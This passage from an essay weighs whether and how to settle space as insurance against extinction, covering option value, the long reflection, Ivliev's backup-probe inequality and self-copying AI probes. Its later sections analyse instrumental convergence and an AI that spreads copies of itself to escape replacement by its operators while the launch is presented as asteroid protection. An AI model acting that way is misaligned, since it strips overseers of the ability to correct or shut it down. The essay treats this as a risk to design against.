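They call even a million years a "comically insignificant interval". On this scale, a civilization has no reason to hurry to launch such a project, and has plenty of time to learn how if it can't yet.

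Almost all the loss from waiting therefore comes from the risk of disaster. By Ord's figures, a 3% chance of destroying the civilization is as bad as losing the galaxies that become unreachable over about 150 million years. Under Bostrom's rule, caution comes first where speed and safety conflict. But if a second site made extinction less likely, the same rule would be a reason to build it early.

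### Expansion too fast to sustain

Fast expansion might also exhaust the resources a civilization depends on. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that the galaxy looks empty because rapidly growing civilizations collapse, while slowly growing ones have not had time to spread everywhere. They cite Easter Island, where the population fell sharply, probably at least partly because resources ran out. They add that a civilization that learned to live within its means could still settle the galaxy later.

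Geometry provides some support for this. If a civilization spreads in all directions at a steady speed, the volume it occupies after t years grows at a rate of 3/t per year. After 300 years, that is 1% a year, however fast its ships are. The rate keeps falling, so a population that kept growing by 1% a year would eventually outgrow its territory. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) discusses how a civilization could avoid this by allowing rapid growth at its frontier but holding population steady in older settlements where resources are running short.

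Wright and colleagues object that Haqq-Misra and Baum treat a galactic civilization as one unit. Early humans spread by forming new tribes on unused land, even though some tribes exhausted their resources. Similarly, colonies could keep multiplying across the galaxy while individual colonies collapsed. This is a good answer to why astronomers see nobody, but it is less reassuring for people whose colony collapses. It also works only if colonies usually start new ones before they fail.

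Haqq-Misra and Baum argue that the lack of alien signals makes it more likely that people need to slow their growth to avoid collapse, but doesn't prove it. The limits to growth might lie beyond a single planet, so a civilization might be able to grow quickly until it had filled its solar system. Something unrelated to growth, such as an asteroid, could also destroy it first.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures over a thousand years. A civilization uses up a stock of resources, collapses if the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, and then recovers with part of the stock restored. The results depend most on how quickly it uses resources and how much it recovers after a collapse. In the future with the most aggressive technological expansion, the basic figures imply that resources run out after about 690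 years. The civilization then loses half its technology and spends 70 years recovering. If it used resources about a third more slowly, it would last the thousand years without collapsing.

Blanco and colleagues chose these figures to fit future scenarios, not from observation. Their model also leaves out access to new resources, the main benefit expansion is supposed to provide. It still illustrates a danger for any settlement programme that takes decades to produce benefits. A society could spend so much on reaching other worlds that it weakened its home world, which would have to supply them.

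### The value of keeping a choice open

Two economics papers from 1974 explain why it can be worth waiting even when a project looks good. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. Development can be postponed but not undone, so developing now has the added drawback of losing the chance to decide later with better information. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Henry showed that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible choices too often. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called *option value*.

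Suppose a civilization's design for self-copying probes has a 90% chance of being sound. A successful launch is worth 1, and a flawed one is worth 0 because the probes would destroy the civilization that sent them. Launching now therefore has an expected value of 0.90.

The civilization could test the design first, but there is a 3% chance that some other disaster destroys everything while it waits. If it finds a flaw, it stays at home, which is worth 0.5. With a perfect test, waiting is worth

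0.97 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.92

If the test finds only half the flaws, half of the flawed designs go ahead anyway, and waiting is worth

0.97 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0) ≈ 0.90

To three decimal places this is 0.897, slightly less than launching now.

| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.900 |
| Wait without testing, then launch | 0.873 |
| Wait for a test that finds half the flaws | 0.897 |
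| Wait for a perfect test | 0.922 |

Waiting without learning anything only adds risk. A perfect test adds about 0.049 to the value of waiting, more than the 0.027 lost to the delay. Waiting is the better choice only if the test finds at least 56% of flaws. A test that found every flaw but also rejected one sound design in twenty would eliminate the advantage of waiting.

The 3% allows about 300 years of testing if the hazard is 1% per century, but about 14 years if it is 20% per century. People who accept everything else in the example could still disagree about whether to wait if they disagree about how dangerous the present is.

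The result also changes if engineers can fix the flaws they find. Suppose finding a flaw leads to a redesign worth 0.9 instead of staying home permanently, which is worth 0.5. Waiting is then worth 0.92, more than launching now, even with the test that finds only half the flaws.

The case for waiting depends heavily on how bad a flawed launch would be. If the probes broke down and left the home civilization as it was, a flawed launch would be worth 0.5 and launching now would be worth 0.95. Waiting would then be a mistake even with a perfect test. When an ordinary settlement fails, lives and money are lost, but people can try again. However, people may be unable to call back self-copying machines or AI systems that might turn on their makers once they have spread.

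Option value doesn't favour delaying every kind of expansion. A small outpost that depends on Earth is reversible, and it teaches people things that no test on Earth can. Turyshev notes that such experiments can create an option before anyone has decided to move large numbers of people. Failing to build a refuge can also be irreversible, if disaster comes before a refuge is ready.

### A long reflection before expansion

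Some philosophers would wait much longer. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction to a low level, then take time to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible on a large scale. He calls this second stage the long reflection. It would mean putting off decisions such as which values and kinds of minds to spread across the galaxy, though it would not require everyone to stop what they were doing.

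In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Anders Sandberg gives a practical reason to do some of this before people spread out. Everyone now lives on Earth or just above it, but people will eventually be too widely dispersed to coordinate, so they may want to settle a few questions first on behalf of all their descendants. Ord makes a similar point about outposts in distant galaxies. While the outposts can still affect each other, they need to avoid spreading war and harmful ideologies, and they need to start developing in a good direction before the expansion of the universe isolates them permanently.

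The order of Ord's stages matters. A thousand years of reflection would put only one in five million reachable galaxies out of reach. But it would carry a 10% chance of extinction if the hazard were 1% per century, or 0.1% if the hazard were 0.01% per century. A long reflection is therefore reasonable for a civilization that is already fairly safe, but very risky for one that isn't. If a few independent sites in the solar system would help make a civilization safe, people could build those first and still put off settling other stars.

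The most serious practical objection to waiting is that rivals may not wait. Haqq-Misra and Baum had used the !Kung San of the Kalahari as an example of a society that grows slowly and lasts. The 2011 paper on interstellar transportation replies that Western civilization spread over the Earth because it expanded rapidly, and the !Kung San did not. One country, company or group of settlers could likewise end the long reflection for everybody by leaving early. The economist Robin Hanson objected in a 2021 blog post, *“Long Reflection” Is Crazy Bad Idea*, that holding everyone back would take a strong world government. Such a government might be reluctant to give up its power when the reflection was over.

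A head start matters less over very long distances if later probes are faster. Suppose a rival launches probes now at 50% of the speed of light, and another civilization launches a million years later at 80%. The later probes overtake the earlier ones after about 1.3 million light-years, before either has reached the Andromeda galaxy. But by then the rival would hold most of the Milky Way, and could have improved its own probes or stopped the other civilization from launching any. It is therefore reasonable for a civilization to wait if it has no rivals or has agreements it can enforce. Otherwise, the case for waiting is weaker, though having a reckless rival doesn't make a flawed design safer to launch.

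Later decision-makers may also make poor use of the choice left open to them. They might ignore the evidence, have worse values than people today, or belong to a government that gains from delay. In the probe example, if leaders follow a perfect test's results only half the time, the test is worth no more than one that finds half the flaws, so launching now would be slightly better. It would help to agree on which results would stop a launch, and who could stop it, before testing, when nobody yet knows whose plans the results will disrupt.

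## AI systems that spread, and whether people can still correct them

An agreement about who can stop a launch does little once the machines have left. It then matters whether the machines still serve the people who sent them, and whether anyone can correct them if they don't. Premise 5, that what survives elsewhere is what was worth insuring, depends on both conditions.

### Whether a rational AI would expand at all

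The astrophysicist Sergey Popov doubts that AI would choose to expand into space. In his 2026 argument, as summarized by Ivliev, civilizations become too complex for people to steer, so they hand more and more of their largest decisions to AI. Popov argues that much of the appeal of settling the galaxy is prestige and romance, and that AI systems would drop any plan with no other justification. Universe Today similarly reports his view that a truly rational AI would reject human motives for space travel.

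Ivliev agrees about prestige but replies that whether expansion is rational depends on its purpose. An AI could refuse to build an empire and still send out small probes as backups. These probes would signal rarely and avoid worlds with life. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from being able to run such a programme without supplies from Earth.

This is a good reply, because Popov's argument removes some motives for expansion and leaves the others untouched. Ivliev sums up the remaining case in an inequality. Expansion is rational if

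pV > c

where p is the chance, per billion years, of a disaster that would end a civilization with no backup, V is the value it places on its survival and heritage, and c is the cost of the programme as a share of its energy budget. Ivliev expects c to be so small that almost any danger justifies some backups. A civilization could then refuse only if it faced no danger at all or didn't care about the distant future.

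### Repairing the inequality

The inequality needs three corrections. V is a value and c is a share of an energy budget, so c has to be converted into the same units as V. The left side assumes that the backup always survives, so p should be multiplied by q, the probability that it does. The inequality also leaves out r, the probability that the programme itself causes the disaster.

Without the programme, the chance of losing everything is p. With it, the chance is roughly p(1 − q) + r. The programme therefore reduces the risk by pq − r, and it is worth its cost if

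pq − r > c/V

If c/V is close to zero, as Ivliev expects, the decision depends almost entirely on whether the risk the programme removes (pq) is greater than the risk it adds (r). Valuing survival more doesn't strengthen the case for the programme, because V multiplies both risks. A civilization that values its future enormously and faces serious danger could still be right to refuse the programme if r is greater than pq.

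The table uses a 1% chance of disaster per century. The other figures are illustrations.

| Main danger and type of programme | q | r | pq − r |
|---|---|---|---|
| War confined to Earth, cautious programme | 90% | 0.1% | +0.8% |
| War confined to Earth, reckless programme | 90% | 1% | −0.1% |
| Hostile AI that can follow the probes, cautious programme | 5% | 0.1% | −0.05% |

In the last two rows, the programme would do harm even if it were free.

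Ivliev's choice of a billion years makes p look large, since a danger with a one in ten million chance of striking each century has a 63% chance of striking at least once in that time. But r has to cover the same period, which also gives self-copying machines more time to go wrong. Low cost can also raise r, because a civilization will probably launch more probes if they cost almost nothing.

### Why many goals could favour spreading

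Popov and Ivliev both ask what a civilization would want its AI to do. An AI system might also spread to pursue its own goals. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) summarizes an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that systems with very different final goals would tend to share certain subgoals. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.

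Suppose a powerful system has the goal of proving as many theorems as possible. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't prove theorems while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, which would let it prove more, and to place a copy of itself near another star, where the copy could carry on if the original were destroyed. A system that wanted to make paper clips or cure diseases could follow the same reasoning. Olson concludes that even if most alien species had no interest in expansion, their accidents with badly designed AI might be among the largest things astronomers could see.

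The argument applies only to a system whose goal has no natural end. A system that has to translate a contract by Friday gains nothing from the resources of a second star. Defenders of Bostrom's argument can reply that the system could never be certain it had achieved even a limited goal, so more resources could always make success slightly more likely. That doubt would justify checking the translation again, but it is a much less convincing reason to settle the galaxy, which carries risks of its own.

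One of those risks is that the copies might turn against the original. An AI system that couldn't be sure of controlling its copies would face the same problem people face with AI. The repaired inequality applies to the system too, and r could be high enough to keep it from spreading.

Another objection is that developers don't choose goals at random. The systems in the argument pursue only one goal, whereas developers try to train AI to accept limits and instructions. The argument is therefore better as a warning about what could happen if that training failed than as a prediction about every advanced system.

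The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in 2024 that AI might not be expansionist because it need not follow the laws of evolution. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* objects that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers would probably have some interest in expanding. Neither point settles much. Omohundro's argument requires only a goal that more resources would serve, not an evolved urge to spread. And an AI could kill its makers without being aggressive, for instance by mishandling their weapons.

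### Whose survival the backup protects

V in the inequality depends on whose values are used, and people and AI systems could value different things. Suppose a probe carries an AI system to another star but no people, embryos or means of raising them. The system may have a 90% chance of surviving a disaster on Earth. But for someone who wants human beings to survive, q is zero, so the programme's value is −r because it adds risk without providing any insurance.

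Being able to shut down a faulty AI system protects people, but a system that values its own continuation would treat shutdown as another disaster to insure against. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a catastrophe will destroy the system this century and a 20% chance that its operators will decide to replace it. A copy beyond the operators' reach with a 90% chance of surviving either event would cut the system's risk of being lost by about 19 percentage points, 18 of them from escaping its operators.

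The same launch could therefore be presented to the public as protection from asteroids even if it mainly protects the AI system from correction by the public. This could happen without anyone lying, because an AI adviser with a slight preference for its own survival might overestimate q and underestimate r, as human enthusiasts do.

Even people who regard AI systems as their heirs would want to know that a system had the values they hoped to pass on, and they could check this much more easily before it left.

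### Hard to destroy, hard to correct

An AI system needs nearly the same abilities to survive a disaster as to survive a recall. If it has many copies, repairs itself, finds its own energy and works without instructions, it is hard to destroy in a war and hard for its makers to stop. Dispersal preserves the system as it is when it leaves, including any mistakes in it.

Suppose each copy obeys a stop order 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that every copy stops is 90% with ten copies, 37% with a hundred and about one in 23,000 with a thousand. If copies can't reproduce, stopping 990 out of a thousand is nearly a complete success. If they can, the remaining ten could replace all the others. (The copies might also share a flaw that makes them all ignore the order.)

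Isolation has a similar drawback. Rendall expected some settlements to protect themselves from hostile AI by cutting off radio contact. Such a settlement would also miss a warning that its own AI was faulty.

The conflict is clearest in deciding what a machine should do when it loses contact with home. If it carries on, people can no longer control it, but if it shuts down, it fails just when the backup is needed. One compromise is a licence that home has to renew. With a hundred-year licence, survivors of a disaster would have up to a century to rebuild a transmitter. But a system that had stopped accepting corrections could also run for up to a century, and the licence would stop it then only if the part that enforced it still worked. It would be safer to let the machine keep maintaining itself while out of contact but forbid it to build anything new.

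People do not yet have reliable ways to oversee the most capable AI systems even on Earth, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that oversight is getting harder. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a compact that covers human oversight and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Taken literally, "always" would rule out sending a self-copying system to another star unless its makers could show that it would still accept correction centuries later.

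### How long a correction takes to arrive

A correction can travel no faster than light, and sending people or new hardware takes far longer.

| Destination | Signal, one way | Question and answer | Sending equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | About three days |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes | Six to nine months, with a good launch date about every 26 months |
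| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 42 years at 10% of the speed of light, 424 years at 1% |

An operator on Earth can supervise machines on the Moon almost in real time. The operator can approve plans for machines on Mars but can't intervene quickly enough to prevent a sudden mistake. If the machines are near another star, the operator learns about each decision years after it takes effect.

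How much a delay matters depends on how fast the system acts. A system that worked a hundred times as fast as a person would do about three days of human work during the longest round-trip signal delay between Earth and Mars, and about 850 years of human work during the round trip to Proxima Centauri. If a flawed system near that star sent its first report to Earth and then doubled its numbers every year, there would be about 360 times as many copies by the time Earth's reply arrived.

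*Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* says that a home planet loses control of interstellar expansion almost as soon as it starts, and that any civilization would recognize this while planning its first mission. The paper gives no model to support this claim. It is plausible for human settlers, who can change their minds on the way, but less certain for machines, whose makers could try to settle their behaviour before launch. That would work only if the makers had predicted correctly.

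Inside the solar system, the main obstacle to correcting an AI is that it might not accept orders. Between stars, even a fully obedient AI would keep following orders for years after its makers came to regret them, because new orders would take that long to arrive.

### Selection for the fastest colonizers

Over many generations, expansion can also change whatever is expanding. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models colonists who land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards new oases. The first seed to reach an oasis owns it, because nobody can enforce property rights at the frontier. Colonists have different values, or values that can change, and each colony makes its own decisions.

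Let x be the distance from one colony to the next and T the time between their foundings, so the frontier moves at speed x/T. The number of successful new colonies that each colony founds is

G = resources at launch / (cost of each seed × number of seeds needed for one to survive)

If G is greater than 1 at the frontier, some colonists can give up a little growth in numbers and use the resources to move faster. Their descendants pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until nobody can go faster without dying out. At that point G equals 1 and x/T is at its maximum. Each frontier colony may launch an immense number of seeds, but on average only one of them founds a colony.

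Tough seeds become extremely valuable under these conditions. In Hanson's example, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million that penetrate twice as far through the dust and radiation of space, or a thousand that penetrate four times as far. Colonists left behind the frontier would mostly want to catch up with it and would have little interest in building a stable civilization where they were.

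If that is how expansion goes, premise 5 fails even without a disaster. Even if the founders sent out people or AI systems that valued art, friendship and caution, the descendants who cared most about moving would end up occupying the frontier.

Selection would also favor settlements that ignore oversight from home, and their advantage would grow with distance. Suppose settlements are ten light-years apart, ships travel at 10% of the speed of light, and each settlement spends 200 years growing before it launches. One generation then takes 300 years. If a settlement 100 light-years from home has to ask permission before each launch, it waits another 200 years for the answer, and a rival that doesn't ask expands 1.7 times as fast. At 1,000 light-years from home, the rival expands almost eight times as fast.

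The effect is weaker when expansion takes a few long jumps. *Space races* points out that the short distances in Hanson's model produce many generations for selection to work on, whereas settlement by long-range probes needs few. In the same example, if jumps are ten light-years, a group that spends 200 years at each stop moves 3.7 times as fast as one that spends 1,000. If jumps are 1,000 light-years, each takes both groups 10,000 years of travel, and the group with shorter stops is only about 8% faster.

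Faithful copying would also weaken selection, because selection needs differences to act on. If every probe ran the same software and corrected copying errors, no line of probes would prioritize speed more than another. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Most biological competition involves only local coordination, within a body or a tribe, and this lets selection take over.

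Hanson's model gives little support to leaving early, even though it describes a race in which speed decides everything. In two cases that he could solve, colonists do better to stay until growth at home slows down, because they gain more from that growth than from a head start. He suggests that colonists who wanted to stay competitive wouldn't leave our solar system until economic growth had stopped speeding up. He also notes that his analysis neglects changing technology and attitudes to risk, which matter most at the beginning.

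### Mistakes that last

Faithful copying solves Hanson's problem, but it would also preserve whatever the founders got wrong. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, could preserve detailed values perfectly. Institutions run by it could then pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

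They call a feature of the future locked in when there was real uncertainty about how it would turn out and some event has removed most of that uncertainty. The feature doesn't have to stay constant, since a civilization could be locked into a cycle of booms and collapses.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant government could train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, then give it control over the police and armed forces. The government would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. It would also reload the original from time to time to check whether later versions had drifted from their purpose. MacAskill compares this to being able to ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret the US Constitution.

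The stored copies are the kind of backup people would want if they were expanding as insurance against catastrophe. They would protect a good constitution from a coup, but also a cruel or merely mistaken one from reformers.

A government could gain permanent power in stages. If it can hold on for ten years, it might use them to secure another twenty, and then use those to secure forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone had the technology to hold power forever.

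Settling space could lock in the division of power even without a world government. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever first holds them could keep them indefinitely. Those first holders would be the groups that were strongest when settlement began if systems went to whoever claimed them first, or the richest groups if systems were auctioned. Later trade could change who holds what, but the result would still depend heavily on the first allocation.

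Strong defences would make sites safer from one another, which supports premise 3, but they would also make it impossible to rescue people from a tyrant who held a star system.

Much of this depends on technology that doesn't exist. The plan requires giving an AGI exactly the intended goal and verifying that it still has that goal after centuries of learning. A government that tried this with today's methods might lock in something it didn't intend. Another objection is that history is too turbulent for anything to last. MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. The comparison shows that turbulence can end, but not that it will end soon. He thinks that events this century will probably remove about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be, mostly through routes other than human extinction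 or an AI takeover.

Some permanent commitments would be welcome, such as a ban on releasing hostile self-copying machines, which would lower the risk from every site. Permanence is much harder to justify for a commitment that people might later have good reasons to change. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* therefore suggests delaying widespread space settlement and restricting early claims to resources beyond Earth. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all the others without using force. Delaying settlement, like testing a probe design, is useful only if people learn something from it.

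### Designs that people could still correct

Several designs try to keep the protection of dispersal without giving up correction.

| Design | What it protects against | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Archive with no AI system | Loss of knowledge, if someone survives to read it | Anyone who can reach it, though it does nothing that needs stopping |
| Probes that can't copy themselves | Disasters around one star, until the probes wear out | Perhaps nobody after launch, but their number can only fall |
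| Limited copying with audits | The same disasters for much longer | The senders and neighbouring probes, while the audits work |
| Limits on each settlement's resources | Disasters that take a lot of energy to cause | An enforcer, or neighbours acting together |
| Updates from a central site | Flaws that people discover after launch | Whoever controls the centre |

An archive is the easiest to justify because r is close to zero, but it is also the least useful on its own. It stops being harmless if it contains instructions for making a pathogen, or an AI system together with the machinery to run it, so the people who fill it need to choose what to leave out.

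Ivliev considers sending one probe to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years, at about one launch a year. If these probes can't copy themselves, a flaw in one can't multiply. The protection they provide eventually runs out as they fail, but slowly. If each probe has a 1% chance of failure per century, the last one would survive for almost 100,000 years on average. A single probe could still do serious damage if it made a navigation error near an inhabited planet, because Ivliev's 10 kg probe, travelling at 1% of the speed of light, has as much energy as about 11,000 tonnes of TNT.

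Allowing probes to copy themselves could extend this protection almost indefinitely. Ivliev rejects open-ended copying in favour of local audits, conditions for shutting down and a sender who can terminate every machine. Under this plan, each successful probe produces two or three others, and their number reaches between a million and a billion within a few million years. Ivliev calls this bounded growth, but 10,000 probes that tripled in every generation would pass a billion in eleven generations. To keep growth bounded, every generation of probes, wherever it is, has to follow a working rule for when to stop copying.

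To keep the chance that any of a billion probes breaks the rule below 1%, each probe's chance of doing so would have to be about one in 100 billion or less. A probe that lost its limit would keep copying after the others had stopped, so selection would favour the fault that the audits were meant to catch. Stopping the probes from Earth would also be slow. At one probe per star, a million probes would extend about 460 light-years from Earth, so a stop order would take about 460 years to reach the most distant one, and with a billion probes it would take thousands of years.

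Insurance doesn't need that many machines. In the backup-copy model, eight independent sites, each with a 10% risk of loss per century, were enough for a million centuries. A safer rule would let probes replace lost ones but never increase their total number. Neighbouring probes would have to agree that a probe was lost before replacing it, because otherwise a broken radio could lead to an unnecessary copy. This rule would give most of the benefit of Ivliev's plan with about a hundred-millionth as many machines that could go wrong.

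The AI on board self-replicating probes would remain a problem. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, favours such probes, but says they need AI that is capable enough to run them and constrained enough not to cause harm. These requirements conflict, because a probe that has to mine unfamiliar rock, repair unexpected faults and plan for centuries needs general skills, which are also useful for getting around constraints. Machines that only replace a few standard parts in a known place need much less general skill.

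Resource limits restrict what a settlement can do rather than what it wants. Stone suggests finding the minimum energy needed to cause a galaxy-wide disaster and forbidding any settlement to control that much. An enforcer would control more than the limit so that it could stop violators. The limit would help against a disaster that required the energy of a hundred stars, but not against hostile probes or software, which need little energy. Settlements could also get around the limit by pooling their resources. Stone worries most about the enforcer, which might become corrupt, drift from its purpose or cause the disaster itself. Neighbours could enforce the limit jointly instead, but a few that rejected it might combine and become too strong for the rest to stop.

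Stone also suggests that AI systems at every star behave in the same predictable way and receive updates about new dangers and better moral ideas from a central site. This is the only design in the table that aims to correct mistakes nobody knew about at launch. But anyone who captured the centre could reach every settlement, and Stone acknowledges that the centre would be a single point of failure.

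A waiting period would reduce the danger of a bad update. Suppose two settlements lie ten light-years from home in opposite directions, and one tests each update for five years. Its warning would reach the other settlement 25 years after the update did, so the other settlement should wait at least 25 years before installing it. The wait would also delay urgent corrections, but orders to stop could be exempt.

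Sharing control of those orders would also help. If one site holds the only key and has a 10% chance of being captured, an enemy has a 10% chance of being able to shut everything down. If five sites each hold a key, with the same chance of capture, and a stop order needs three keys, that chance falls to 0.9%. If each key also has a 10% chance of being destroyed, the chance that too few remain to stop a faulty system is 0.9% as well. Both figures assume that the sites fail independently. Collecting three keys would take hours at most within the solar system, but years between stars.
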